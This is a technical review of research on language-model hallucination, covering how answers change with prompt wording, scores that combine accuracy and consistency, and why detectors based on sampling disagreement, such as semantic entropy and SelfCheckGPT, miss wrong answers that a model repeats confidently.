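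This objection applies only partly to the results above. Faulty scoring made accuracy vary widely in Hua and colleagues' tests, whereas on Med-HALT accuracy barely changed even though individual answers did. A good deal of instability also remained in their tests when people marked the answers. Annotators read the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, and 73% of the questions received the same verdict every time. The share was 88% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 52% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

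An unchanged verdict can also mean that the model was wrong every time. Hua and colleagues' SimpleQA figure is for GPT-4.1-mini, which gets most of these questions wrong. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model answered 15.7% of SimpleQA questions correctly in their original wording but only 8.4% correctly in every wording. Nearly half of its right answers therefore failed at least once, though the verdict could still be stable on most questions. Hua and colleagues varied the instructions, while Faghih and colleagues varied the question itself.

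### Free-form answers

Faghih and colleagues filled several of the gaps that Ganesh and colleagues left. They tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and the Qwen3 family, both from 2025, and collected free-form answers. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. The researchers discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks of meaning. Human annotators agreed with the checks on 97% of the SimpleQA pairs and 98% of the TruthfulQA pairs. The researchers turned off random sampling so that differences between answers would come from the wording of the prompt.

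The strictest score, called reliable capability, is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in the original wording and in every paraphrase.

| | SimpleQA: original wording | Every wording | TruthfulQA: original wording | Every wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 25.0% | 76.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 7.6% | 56.6% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.2% | 1.6% | 65.2% | 44.1% |
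| Qwen3 32B with reasoning | 3.8% | 0.8% | 81.8% | 69.8% |

About a third of GPT-4.1's correct answers on SimpleQA did not stay correct across every paraphrase of the question. Its overall accuracy barely reflects this. When Faghih and colleagues took the most common verdict across the wordings of each question, the verdict changed on 13.9% of the questions, but gains and losses cancelled out, leaving accuracy at 38.4%, practically the same as for the original wording.

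Having Qwen3 32B reason through intermediate steps before answering made it much more reliable on TruthfulQA. It didn't help on SimpleQA, presumably because reasoning can't supply obscure facts that the model never learned.

Faghih and colleagues also report the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one wording, as an estimate of what it has learned. They argue that a free-form answer is very unlikely to be right by luck. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) is similar but more cautious about questions that a model answers correctly until someone rewords them. It argues that the model may have learned the fact, but that inconsistency is only a practical sign of this, because it is hard to establish directly what a model knows.

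The gap between the two figures led Faghih and colleagues to try a mitigation method in which the model first paraphrases the question, then answers using all the versions. They count it as an improvement for six of seven models because accuracy on SimpleQA rose. For GPT-3.5, right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because the model declined to answer far fewer questions. For Qwen3 8B, right answers rose by 1.3 percentage points and wrong answers by 28. The method failed badly at reducing hallucination in these two models. It did better on GPT-4.1, where right answers rose by 2.4 points and wrong answers by only 0.2.

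When a model answers a question incorrectly under every wording, these scores do not separate a stable error from a string of unrelated guesses, which is the distinction that the three classes draw. Each SimpleQA or TruthfulQA answer is labelled correct, incorrect or not attempted. If a model names Lyon under one wording and Marseille under another, and both are wrong, the labels agree even though the answers differ.

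### Other joint scores

Several groups have tried to combine accuracy and consistency, and their scores differ mainly in what they compare. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, fold both into one number, Consistency-Rebalanced Accuracy (CoRA):

CoRA = A · (1 − (A − S))

Here A is the ordinary accuracy and S is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in every variation. The variations shuffle, remove or replace the wrong options, which gives 26 versions of each question in MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. CoRA reverses the ranking of two models on MedQA. MedLlama3 has an accuracy of 0.74 and BioMedical Llama3 0.73, but their S values are 0.18 and 0.31, so their CoRA scores are 0.32 and 0.42.

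The correction penalizes weak models too lightly, because the gap between A and S cannot exceed A. BioMistral has an accuracy of 0.38 and an S of 0.11, so only 29% of its right answers stay right under every variation, compared with 42% for BioMedical Llama3. But BioMistral's consistency factor is higher, at 0.73 against 0.58. Dividing S by A would avoid this.

Nalbandyan and colleagues report the range of accuracy across prompts separately from a consistency rate, which is the share of all pairs of answers to a question that agree, averaged over the benchmark. This rate is prompt self-consistency with pairs drawn without replacement. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B had consistency rates of 72% and 71%, although Llama-3.1 was 6.6 percentage points more accurate.

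*RoParQ* (2025) introduces XParaCon, which measures how much a model's accuracy varies across three wordings of each question. It averages the standard deviation for each question over the benchmark and takes the negative base-2 logarithm, so an average deviation of 0.25 gives a score of 2. Higher scores mean more consistent accuracy, but a model that got every wording of every question wrong would have a deviation of zero and an infinitely high score, so XParaCon is only meaningful alongside accuracy.

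Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose 12 measures for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. They measure prompt robustness by dividing the average accuracy under paraphrased prompts by the accuracy under the original prompts, capping the result at 1. By this formula, GPT-4.1 would score about 0.98 on Faghih and colleagues' SimpleQA data, even though a third of its originally correct answers do not stay correct under every paraphrase.

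The scores also treat a wrong answer differently depending on whether it stays the same:

| Score | What it compares | Same wrong answer under every prompt | A different wrong answer each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Chosen options | Stable | Unstable |
| Consistency rate | Final answers | Stable | Unstable |
| Correct in every wording | Labels | Not correct | Not correct |
| CoRA | Right or wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
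| XParaCon | Right or wrong | Stable | Stable |
| Prompt robustness | Average accuracy | No effect | No effect |

Only the first two can distinguish a repeated error from a series of different ones, and their papers apply them to multiple-choice questions or to mathematics, where software can check whether two answers are equivalent. Faghih and colleagues do the same for their mathematics questions, counting each wrong number as a separate answer. For names and dates, a researcher could group the answers by meaning, as in semantic entropy, but across prompts instead of samples from one prompt. That would introduce the grouping mistakes that Farquhar and colleagues found with "1998" and "1 October 1998", which could make a stable error look random.

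## Why uncertainty-based detectors pass repeated wrong answers

A system that answers users' questions has no reference answers to check against, so it needs a detector to estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong and decide which to withhold. Many detectors run the same prompt several times and measure how much the answers differ. This works when a false answer changes from sample to sample. If the model gives the same false answer every time, the detector finds no disagreement and scores it the same as a correct answer repeated every time.

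### One repeated answer, two detectors

In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) asked the model LLaDA three times which sport Masahito Noto plays. LLaDA answered baseball every time, but the reference answer is football.

If seven more samples also name baseball, all ten answers form one group and the semantic entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers. No entropy cut-off can therefore separate this false answer from a correct one repeated just as consistently.

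Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, proposed a detector that compares an answer with further samples one at a time. In one version, a language model reads each sample and says whether it supports the answer. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the score is the average:

S = (1/N) Σ x_n

Here N is the number of samples and x_n is the value for sample n. A score S near 0 means the answer is probably factual, and near 1 means it is probably hallucinated. Every sample supports "baseball", so S = 0. Another version, which uses a classifier to estimate the probability that each sample contradicts the answer, would also give a score close to 0.

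Both detectors do well on a different LLaDA error. When asked who composed "The Mission", LLaDA answered "various", "James Horner" and "The Doors" in three samples, while the reference answer is Ennio Morricone. Each answer forms its own group, so the entropy is ln 3, about 1.10. If "James Horner" is the answer being tested, neither of the other samples supports it, so S = 1.

Manakul and colleagues argue that a model's samples will agree when it has learned about a subject and differ when it is making things up. They compare the openings "Lionel Messi is a", which has one obvious continuation, and "John Smith is a", which has many. This argument doesn't cover openings where the model strongly favours one wrong continuation. Their test material probably made this gap harder to notice, because it consisted of 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, and long passages contain many invented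 details that can vary between samples.

A detector that measures only disagreement gives its lowest possible score to wrong answers that never vary, so it can't rank them as more suspect than right answers. Its AUROC on these errors is therefore at most 0.5, which it reaches only if every right answer is unanimous too. If 80% of the right answers are unanimous, the AUROC is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.

### Errors that return in every sample

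In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether other kinds of detector have the same problem. They first generated an answer by choosing the most likely token at every step, then sampled 15 more with some randomness. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and an inconsistent error if at least one sample differed in meaning.

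These errors repeat across samples of one prompt. Tan and colleagues did not reword the questions or check whether the model otherwise knew the fact.

The experiments used questions from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a science dataset, and four models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each combination of model and dataset had two test sets, each with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The wrong answers were all self-consistent errors in one set and all inconsistent errors in the other.

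The study covered four families of detectors. Token probability averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in the answer. P(True) shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and takes the probability of "true". Semantic entropy represented the detectors that resample. The probe was a small neural network that read the model's activations at the last token. Tan and colleagues tested it both on the dataset that supplied its training examples and on the other one. Averaged over the eight combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC values were:

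| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | Smallest and largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.09 to 0.15 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.33 to 0.47 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.06 to 0.14 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three untrained detectors on inconsistent errors and the worst on self-consistent ones, where it scored below 0.5 in six of the eight combinations. It scored slightly above 0.5 in the other two, probably because its calculation also uses token probabilities, so unanimous answers don't all get the same value.

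The drop for semantic entropy results partly from the test's design, since Tan and colleagues selected errors without disagreement and semantic entropy measures disagreement. The other drops are more informative because they show that repeated errors also resemble right answers in their token probabilities and, to a lesser extent, in the model's activations.

Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of task and model, against 0.69 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. They counted every wrong answer as an error, including consistent ones, and concluded that arbitrary errors must be a main category of error. That may well have been true of their models, but the classifier could outperform semantic entropy on a model that mostly repeats its errors.

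Self-consistent errors seem to make up a larger share of all errors in larger models. Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As model size increased, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Suppose a small model makes 1,500 errors, of which 300 are self-consistent, and a larger one makes 600 errors, including the same 300. The self-consistent share rises from 20% to 50%, so a resampling detector would perform worse on the larger model, even though that model makes fewer errors. All nine models date from 2024, so the counts don't show whether the pattern continues in current ones.

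### Asking a second model

Repeated errors often differ between models. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the question and the answer to a second model, called the verifier, and trained another probe on the verifier's activations. The final score combines the two probes:

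score = (1 − λ) · s_M + λ · s_V

Here s_M is the error score from the original model's probe, s_V is the score from the verifier's probe, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 chosen on separate validation data. The average AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.81 to 0.86 for probes trained on the same dataset and from 0.75 to 0.83 for probes trained on the other one. The method needs only one pass through the verifier, whereas comparing sampled answers from two models takes 10 to 20 additional generations. However, the method requires access to both models' activations.

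Part of the gain may come from using a verifier with more knowledge. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B to SciQ questions, the original probe scored 0.83. With the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as verifier, the score rose to 0.87, and the best λ was 1, so the combined score used only the verifier. But the smaller Llama3.2-3B also helped. Its probe scored 0.81 alone and 0.85 when combined with the original, so it must have contributed information that the original probe lacked.

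A second model helps only where its errors differ from the first model's. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) recommends checking answers against external evidence as the most direct way to detect errors that a model has learned as facts, since the model can repeat them confidently and consistently.

### How much of the drop is built in

To examine the circularity problem, Darshan and colleagues drew three answers per question from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects. They counted a question as a hallucination if none of the three answers contained the reference answer. They called the error a "ghost" if at least two of the answers matched and "flickering" if all three differed.

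Disagreement scores had AUROCs of 0.34 to 0.55 for ghosts and 0.80 to 0.96 for flickering errors. Darshan and colleagues warn against taking this gap at face value, because the disagreement score is almost the same as the quantity that defines the two groups. The absolute correlation between the two measures was at least 0.94 for every model and dataset.

They therefore kept the groups fixed and scored the answers in two other ways. When the score measured word overlap between full responses, flickering errors were still easier to detect than repeated ones, by 0.13 to 0.29. When it measured the distance between numerical representations of the responses' meaning, the gap was 0.08 to 0.26. The gap was positive in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, though both measures still used the samples that had defined the groups.

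A stricter test used 18 samples per question from LLaDA, nine to assign the groups and the other nine to score them. The gap remained clear on TriviaQA, at about 0.3 for both word overlap and meaning, and was smaller on HotpotQA. On PopQA it almost vanished, at 0.07 for word overlap and 0.02 for meaning. Each dataset had only 50 questions, so this is weak evidence either way.

LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which fills in an answer over many steps instead of writing it from left to right, so a detector can study a single run instead of comparing samples. A classifier that followed how the answer settled during that run scored 0.60 to 0.79 on ghosts, about 0.1 lower than on flickering errors. Ghosts can therefore be detected to some extent, but they remain harder to detect than flickering errors even when the detector doesn't measure disagreement. LLaDA's average confidence didn't help,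 since on TriviaQA it was 0.95 for both right and wrong answers.

The mix of errors can make the same detector look good on one model and poor on another. On TriviaQA, ghosts made up 77% of LLaDA's hallucinations, and the disagreement score had an overall AUROC of

0.774 × 0.506 + 0.226 × 0.963 ≈ 0.61

For Dream, another diffusion model, the ghost share was 30%, and the same calculation gives 0.77. The detector did no better on Dream's ghosts and worse on its flickering errors. The detector's overall score was higher only because Dream repeated its wrong answers less often. When asked for Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong titles.

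These shares depend heavily on the test for whether two answers match. Requiring each answer to imply the other, instead of comparing words, reduced LLaDA's ghost share on PopQA from 65% to 20%. The groups also include some replies that are not false answers. When asked about the religion of St George's Cathedral, Llama 3.1 8B replied three times that there are several such cathedrals and that it could not determine the answer, and this counted as a ghost. Right answers marked wrong seem to be a smaller problem, since an automated recheck of 1,214 LLaDA ghosts found only six correct answers.

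Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, drew five samples per question and kept only questions with highly consistent answers. They filtered right and wrong answers in the same way, which makes their comparison fairer in one respect. Semantic entropy then scored between 0.58 and 0.71 on two Llama models and three datasets. These scores were lower than on the full datasets in four of the six cases and higher in two, though the paper describes the result as a collapse. The filter probably let through some answers that still varied a little.

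Liew and colleagues' own detector adds slight random noise to the model's numerical representation of the question and measures how much this changes the gradient, the adjustment to the parameters that would make the model's answer more likely. They expect the gradient to change less for well-supported facts than for memorised errors. The method scored 0.70 to 0.78 on the filtered questions, though in one case it beat the best alternative by only 0.005. It requires access to the model's parameters, and Liew and colleagues acknowledge that it may flag rare facts that are true.

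### Do detectors track correctness or stability?

Ganesh and colleagues studied detectors using answers that were stable or unstable across prompts. They conclude that detectors detect consistency rather than correctness, but their results support a weaker version of this claim.

They took four scores from each of their 16 models, using only the benchmark's default prompt. The first is the perplexity of the chosen option. The second, entropy, measures how evenly the model spreads its preference over all the options. The third, surprisal, compares the model's internal representation of the question with its representation of the question and answer together. For the fourth, SelfCheck, they asked the model whether the statement is correct and took the probability of "Yes". SelfCheck is based on the idea of SelfCheckGPT but does no resampling, so it is closer to P(True).

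For each model, Ganesh and colleagues averaged a detector's scores over the right answers and over the wrong ones. This gave 16 pairs of averages, which they compared with a Wilcoxon test. The test ranks the 16 differences by size and checks whether positive and negative differences balance out. A low p-value means that such a lopsided result would be unlikely if the detector had no general tendency to score right and wrong answers differently. They then repeated the test for prompt-agnostic and prompt-sensitive answers. The p-values were:

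| Detector | TruthfulQA: right or wrong | Stable or unstable | Wiki-FACTOR: right or wrong | Stable or unstable | Med-HALT: right or wrong | Stable or unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | .899 | <.001 | .039 | <.001 | <.001 | <.001 |
| Entropy | .063 | <.001 | <.001 | <.001 | .404 | <.001 |
| Surprisal | .782 | .025 | .231 | .003 | .003 | .008 |
| SelfCheck | .065 | <.001 | .001 | .058 | .003 | <.001 |

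At the usual significance threshold of .05, the detectors separated stable from unstable answers in 11 of 12 tests, but right from wrong answers in six. This gap is clearest on TruthfulQA, where none of the detectors separated right from wrong answers. It is least evident on Wiki-FACTOR, where entropy distinguished both pairs (p < .001) and SelfCheck separated right from wrong answers (p = .001) but narrowly failed to separate stable from unstable ones (p = .058).

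The SelfCheck exception isn't robust. When Ganesh and colleagues lowered the threshold for a stable answer from 0.8 to 0.7, SelfCheck's p-value for stability on Wiki-FACTOR fell below .001. But its p-value for correctness rose from .001 to .176, and perplexity's p-value for correctness on Med-HALT rose from below .001 to .072. The threshold doesn't affect which answers are right, so something else must have differed between the two sets of tests. The individual p-values for correctness should therefore be read with some caution.

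A test on model averages is also weak evidence of how well a detector works. If the average score were 0.51 for stable answers and 0.50 for unstable ones in all 16 models, the p-value would be about .00003, but the detector might be almost useless on individual answers. A detector can also work when right and wrong answers have the same average score, if the distributions of their scores differ enough. Ganesh and colleagues accept that averaging may hide some predictive power. The test also treats the 16 models as independent, although several come from the same family.

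The tests never compare stable errors with stable correct answers. Stable answers may be correct more often than unstable ones, in which case a detector of stability would also partly detect correctness, and vice versa. Testing a detector only on answers that are stable across prompts would show whether it passes repeated errors.

### Where no answer exists

Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, classifies errors by the detectors that should be able to catch them. The taxonomy combines consistency across samples with certainty measured from token probabilities. It covers detectors that resample, detectors that use token probabilities, and judges, which are language models asked to assess the answer:

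| | Wrong answer varies | Same wrong answer repeats |
|---|---|---|
| **High token probability** | Drift: resampling or a judge | Entrenched: only an independent judge |
| **Low token probability** | Confabulation: all three | Knotted: token probabilities or a judge |

Chauhan tested 15 detectors on Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, with about 500 questions from each of four datasets. TriviaQA and PopQA have ordinary factual questions, HaluEval has questions designed to provoke hallucinations, and the SelfAware questions have no known answer.

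On TriviaQA, the best detector of each kind had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.84 for Llama-3-8B but only 0.63 to 0.68 for the two stronger models. This fits the finding that repeated errors make up a larger share of errors in larger models. There was no such decline on PopQA, where GPT-4o's errors were, if anything, easier to detect than Llama's.

Chauhan also predicted that questions about popular subjects would fall mostly into the Entrenched cell, and they did, with shares of 53% to 87%. But the test included right answers as well as errors, and a model that knows a popular subject well will give the same answer with high probability every time. The result is therefore weak evidence about hallucination.

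On SelfAware, where the right response is to admit that the answer is unknown, between 88% and 93% of responses counted as fabrications, and almost every detector performed close to chance or worse. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 detectors scored below 0.5. P(True) fell from 0.68 on TriviaQA to 0.33 on SelfAware, and even the judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached only 0.53. Chauhan calls this a universal blind spot of methods that use only a model's outputs. When a model lacks the knowledge but confidently repeats a fabrication, its samples agree, its token probabilities are high, and a judge may lack the same knowledge. Chauhan proposes sending such questions to refusal or retrieval before any detector scores the answers.

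The detectors clearly fail, but the reason is less certain. For GPT-4o and Gemini, Chauhan measured consistency by exact matches between samples. This score was 0 for every question, yet the threshold placed all the responses in the two cells for repeated answers. Only the Llama results, with 65% of responses in those cells, are real evidence of repetition.

The dataset also changes the detector's task, which is to rank admissions of ignorance above fabricated answers. A model may well rate "I'm not sure" as less likely to be true than a fluent fabrication, which could push P(True) below 0.5 even without repetition. A script marked the responses by searching for phrases such as "I don't know", so it could count a response that questioned the premise in other words as a fabrication. It found only 36 to 60 acceptable responses per model, so the margins of error are wide.

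Chauhan then tested whether Llama-3-8B's activations contained a signal that its outputs lacked. A linear probe on the last layer, trained to predict correctness on TriviaQA, scored 0.72 on other TriviaQA questions but 0.44 on SelfAware (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.52). This test used a model compressed to 4 bits to save memory, but repeating it at 16 bits gave almost the same SelfAware score, 0.43.

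Results differed on earlier layers. At 16 bits, the probe scored 0.63 on layer 8, 0.47 on layer 16 and 0.61 on layer 24. After a correction for testing four layers, only layer 8 was distinguishable from chance, with an interval of 0.51 to 0.73. Training the probe on half of SelfAware didn't help, but that half contained only 18 acceptable responses.

The near-chance result on the last layer therefore shows that one probe failed to transfer from trivia to unanswerable questions, not that probes in general miss repeated errors. Tan and colleagues' probes still scored about 0.75 on self-consistent errors from a dataset they were not trained on, and probes can catch confident errors about facts the model knows.

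## Finding confident errors on facts the model knows

Researchers need a collection of confident errors on known facts to test whether a probe, or any other mitigation method, catches them. A ready-made benchmark can't supply this collection, because models differ in which facts they know and which of those they get wrong. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) therefore built a separate collection for each model and named the errors CHOKE, short for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". Simhi and colleagues extended this work in *HACK*, where they renamed the errors certainty misalignment (CM).

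An error counts only if the model first answers the question correctly in all six attempts and then gives a wrong answer under a different, harmless-looking prompt. Its certainty in that wrong answer must also exceed a threshold.

### Knowledge and certainty

*HACK* sorts errors along two axes. The knowledge axis records whether the model has learned the right answer, and the certainty axis records how strongly it favours the wrong one:

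| | Model knows the right answer | Model doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| **High certainty** | Certainty misalignment | Uninformed guess |
| **Low certainty** | Hesitation | Informed hedging |

The name "uninformed guess" is a little misleading, since the cell also includes misconceptions that the model memorised in training.

A certainty score and a cut-off are enough to classify an error as certain or uncertain. It is harder to establish whether the model knows the relevant fact, because nobody can look in its parameters to see which facts it has learned. The first check is an attempt to infer this from the model's answers.

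### Six right answers, then a wrong one

One of the TriviaQA questions is "What is the national animal of Greenland?", and the reference answer is the polar bear. In the first check, Llama-3.1-8B sees the question after three worked examples. It answers once by choosing the most likely token at every step and five more times with some randomness. The model counts as knowing the fact only if all six answers match the reference exactly. Llama's answer was "Polar bear", so it met this requirement.

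Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters passed this check on 65% to 67% of the questions in TriviaQA and 31% to 35% of those in Natural Questions. They gave no right answer in six attempts on 29% to 32% of the TriviaQA questions and 60% to 64% of the Natural Questions ones. Simhi and colleagues dropped the remaining 3% to 5%.

The check is somewhat easier to pass than six out of six suggests, because the five samples use a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely tokens even more likely. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and a single wrong one 0.3, and each is one token long. At this temperature, the chance of sampling the right answer rises to 0.84, so the model passes 43% of the time. Some "known" facts may therefore be ones for which the model already gave a wrong answer substantial probability.

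In the second check, the prompt for the Greenland question included the instruction "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate" and one worked example about the author of *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Llama now answered "Arctic fox". With a similar instruction, Gemma-2-9B changed its answer for the name of a solid with five flat faces from "pentahedron" to "pentagon".

As in the Java Trench case, every altered prompt had one worked example instead of three, and no comparison run used one example without added text. The error rates below therefore reflect both the new wording and the loss of two examples.

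Simhi and colleagues don't report how certain the model was of "Arctic fox", so we can't tell whether this error on a known fact was a confident one.

### Setting the certainty threshold

The third check uses the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most likely tokens, or semantic entropy. For each measure, the researchers look for the threshold that best separates wrong answers from right ones:

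T* = argmin_t ( Σ 1[C(H_i) > t] + Σ 1[C(F_j) < t] )

Here H_i is a wrong answer, F_j is a right answer, C is the certainty and t is a possible threshold. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first sum counts wrong answers that the model is certain of, and the second counts right answers that it is unsure of. T* is the threshold that minimizes the total of the two sums. Low semantic entropy means high certainty, so the inequalities are reversed for that measure.

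The result depends heavily on how many answers of each kind go into the formula. Right answers are far more common. Under one of the prompts in the first version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues had 18,916 right answers and 691 errors for Mistral-7B on TriviaQA. An invented example with 100 errors and 900 right answers shows what this does to the threshold:

| Certainty | Errors | All right answers | Sample of 100 right answers |
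|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 180 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 675 | 75 |

With all the right answers included, a threshold between 0.3 and 0.6 gives a total of 50 + 45 = 95, while one between 0.6 and 0.9 gives 20 + 225 = 245. The lower threshold has the smaller total, so half of the errors count as confident. With only 100 right answers, the totals are 50 + 5 = 55 and 20 + 25 = 45, which favors the higher threshold and reduces the share of errors that count as confident to 20%.

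Simhi and colleagues chose equal numbers because they wanted to show that confident errors on known facts exist, and a critic could have said that the natural ratio inflated the count. The drawback of the stricter threshold is that the model also appears unsure of more of its right answers (25% instead of 5% in the example).

"High certainty" is still relative, because the formula picks the best threshold for each model and dataset, even if few people would call a model certain at that level. The published examples of CHOKE include an answer from Mistral-Instruct whose first token had a probability of 0.99 and one from Gemma whose first token had a probability of only 0.31.

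### How common these errors are

Under a changed prompt, the three models wrongly answered 3.7% to 6.4% of the TriviaQA questions whose answers they knew, and 7.1% to 13.9% of such questions in Natural Questions. The choice of prompt made less difference than the dataset. On Natural Questions, Llama's rate was 11.9% with prompts that ask for accuracy and 12.6% with prompts written in the voice of characters such as a nervous grandmother.

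Between 9% and 43% of these errors had high certainty. This range covers six models, three certainty measures and both datasets, with each figure averaged over seven groups of everyday prompts. For Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the shares were:

| Certainty measure | Mistral: TriviaQA | Natural Questions | Mistral-Instruct: TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 17.6% | 39.6% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
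| Gap between top two tokens | 18.1% | 42.1% | 21.8% | 27.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2% | 20.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% |

These percentages are shares of the errors on known facts, which are uncommon. Mistral-7B knows the answers to about 311 of 1,000 Natural Questions items. A changed prompt makes it answer about 28 of these wrongly, and about 11 of those errors have high certainty by first-token probability. The model never gave the right answer to another 642 questions. The same calculation for TriviaQA gives about six confident errors on known facts per 1,000 questions. The estimates are rough because the percentages come from runs with slightly different settings, but confident errors on known facts probably make up only a percent or two of all wrong answers. A method could remove all of them without noticeably changing accuracy.

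Mistral's share on Natural Questions is twice as high by first-token probability as by semantic entropy. Part of the reason may be that a wrong answer can share its first token with the right one, and only semantic entropy compares whole answers. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine". The probability of "Adam" includes the probability of both names, so it overstates how certain the model is of "Adam Levine". Simhi and colleagues also found that confident errors tend to start with shorter tokens than uncertain errors do, and they have no explanation for this. Shared first tokens might explain it, since short tokens can begin many different answers.

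### Whether the same questions fail again

To test whether confident errors are just noise, Simhi and colleagues checked whether they occur on the same questions when the prompt changes. For each pair of the seven prompt groups, they compared the two sets of confident errors using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. As a baseline, they drew random subsets of the same size from all the errors on known facts under each prompt, 10,000 times.

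When confidence was measured by first-token probability, Mistral-7B's confident errors on Natural Questions had an average similarity of 40.6% across prompts, against 13.6% for random subsets. If two prompts each produced 100 confident errors, they would share about 58 questions at 40.6% similarity and about 24 at 13.6%. On both datasets, the confident errors of all six models overlapped more than random subsets did. The overlap was smaller when confidence was measured by semantic entropy, at 18.2% for Mistral against 6.4% for random subsets.

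The comparison with random subsets doesn't show that confident errors are special, however. A question that leaves a model unsure under one prompt will often leave it unsure under another, so the least certain errors should also overlap. An appendix to the same paper tests this for two of the prompts. The figures for Natural Questions, with the random baseline from the first version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, are:

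| | Random subsets | Least certain errors | Most certain errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4.4% | 17.7% | 21.2% |
| Mistral | 12.5% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Gemma | 5.7% | 23.4% | 26.5% |
| Llama-Instruct | 7.3% | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 11.1% | 16.0% | 31.5% |
| Gemma-Instruct | 7.6% | 18.5% | 31.7% |

In the three base models, most of the overlap beyond chance also appears among the least certain errors, so it seems to arise mainly because a model's certainty about a question stays roughly the same when the prompt changes. In the instruction-tuned models, the confident errors overlap much more than the least certain ones, which is better evidence that confident errors are a distinct group.

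The similarity also depends only on which questions the model gets wrong, so its wrong answers may differ between prompts. If Llama had answered "Arctic fox" under one prompt and "walrus" under another, both times with high certainty, the Greenland question would still count as shared.

Errors are much less similar between different models. Even on questions that both models in a pair knew, the similarity under a changed prompt was only 0.09 to 0.16. A collection built for Llama would therefore be a poor test of a method applied to Gemma.

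### Instruction-tuned and larger models

Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions, makes wrong answers more confident. About 20% of Mistral-7B's errors on known facts had a first-token probability of 0.5 or higher, while about 20% of Mistral-Instruct's had a probability of 0.9 or higher.

Instruction tuning doesn't always raise the share of wrong answers that count as confident, because the researchers set a new threshold for each model. Measured by first-token probability, Mistral's share on Natural Questions fell from 39.6% to 28.7% after instruction tuning, even though its wrong answers had higher probabilities than before. With a fixed cut-off, such as 0.9, the tuned model would have many more confident errors.

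The tuned models also make more errors on known facts in the first place. The counts in the first version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* imply the following rates on Natural Questions under a prompt in which a child asks for help with a school project:

| | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.6% | 14.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.7% | 16.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.8% | 9.5% |

Increasing model size doesn't seem to reduce certainty in errors. Gemma-2-27B made its errors with about the same certainty as the 9-billion-parameter version, and in some cases slightly more. This is only one comparison, and both models date from 2024.

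Yeom and colleagues studied a wider range, from 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, including the newer Qwen3.5 family. Instead of asking each question under several prompts, they examined the probabilities at the moment when the model began its answer. They added up the probabilities of all first tokens that could begin the right answer, such as "Saint" and "St" for Saint Basil's Cathedral. If the total was at least 0.2 and the model still answered wrongly, they called the error a commitment failure. The Llama results, for 3,000 questions per model, were:

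| Instruction-tuned model | All errors | Commitment failures | Of these, wrong from the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 401 (16% of errors) | 84 (3%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,054 | 577 (28%) | 157 (8%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 178 (9%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 (10%) |

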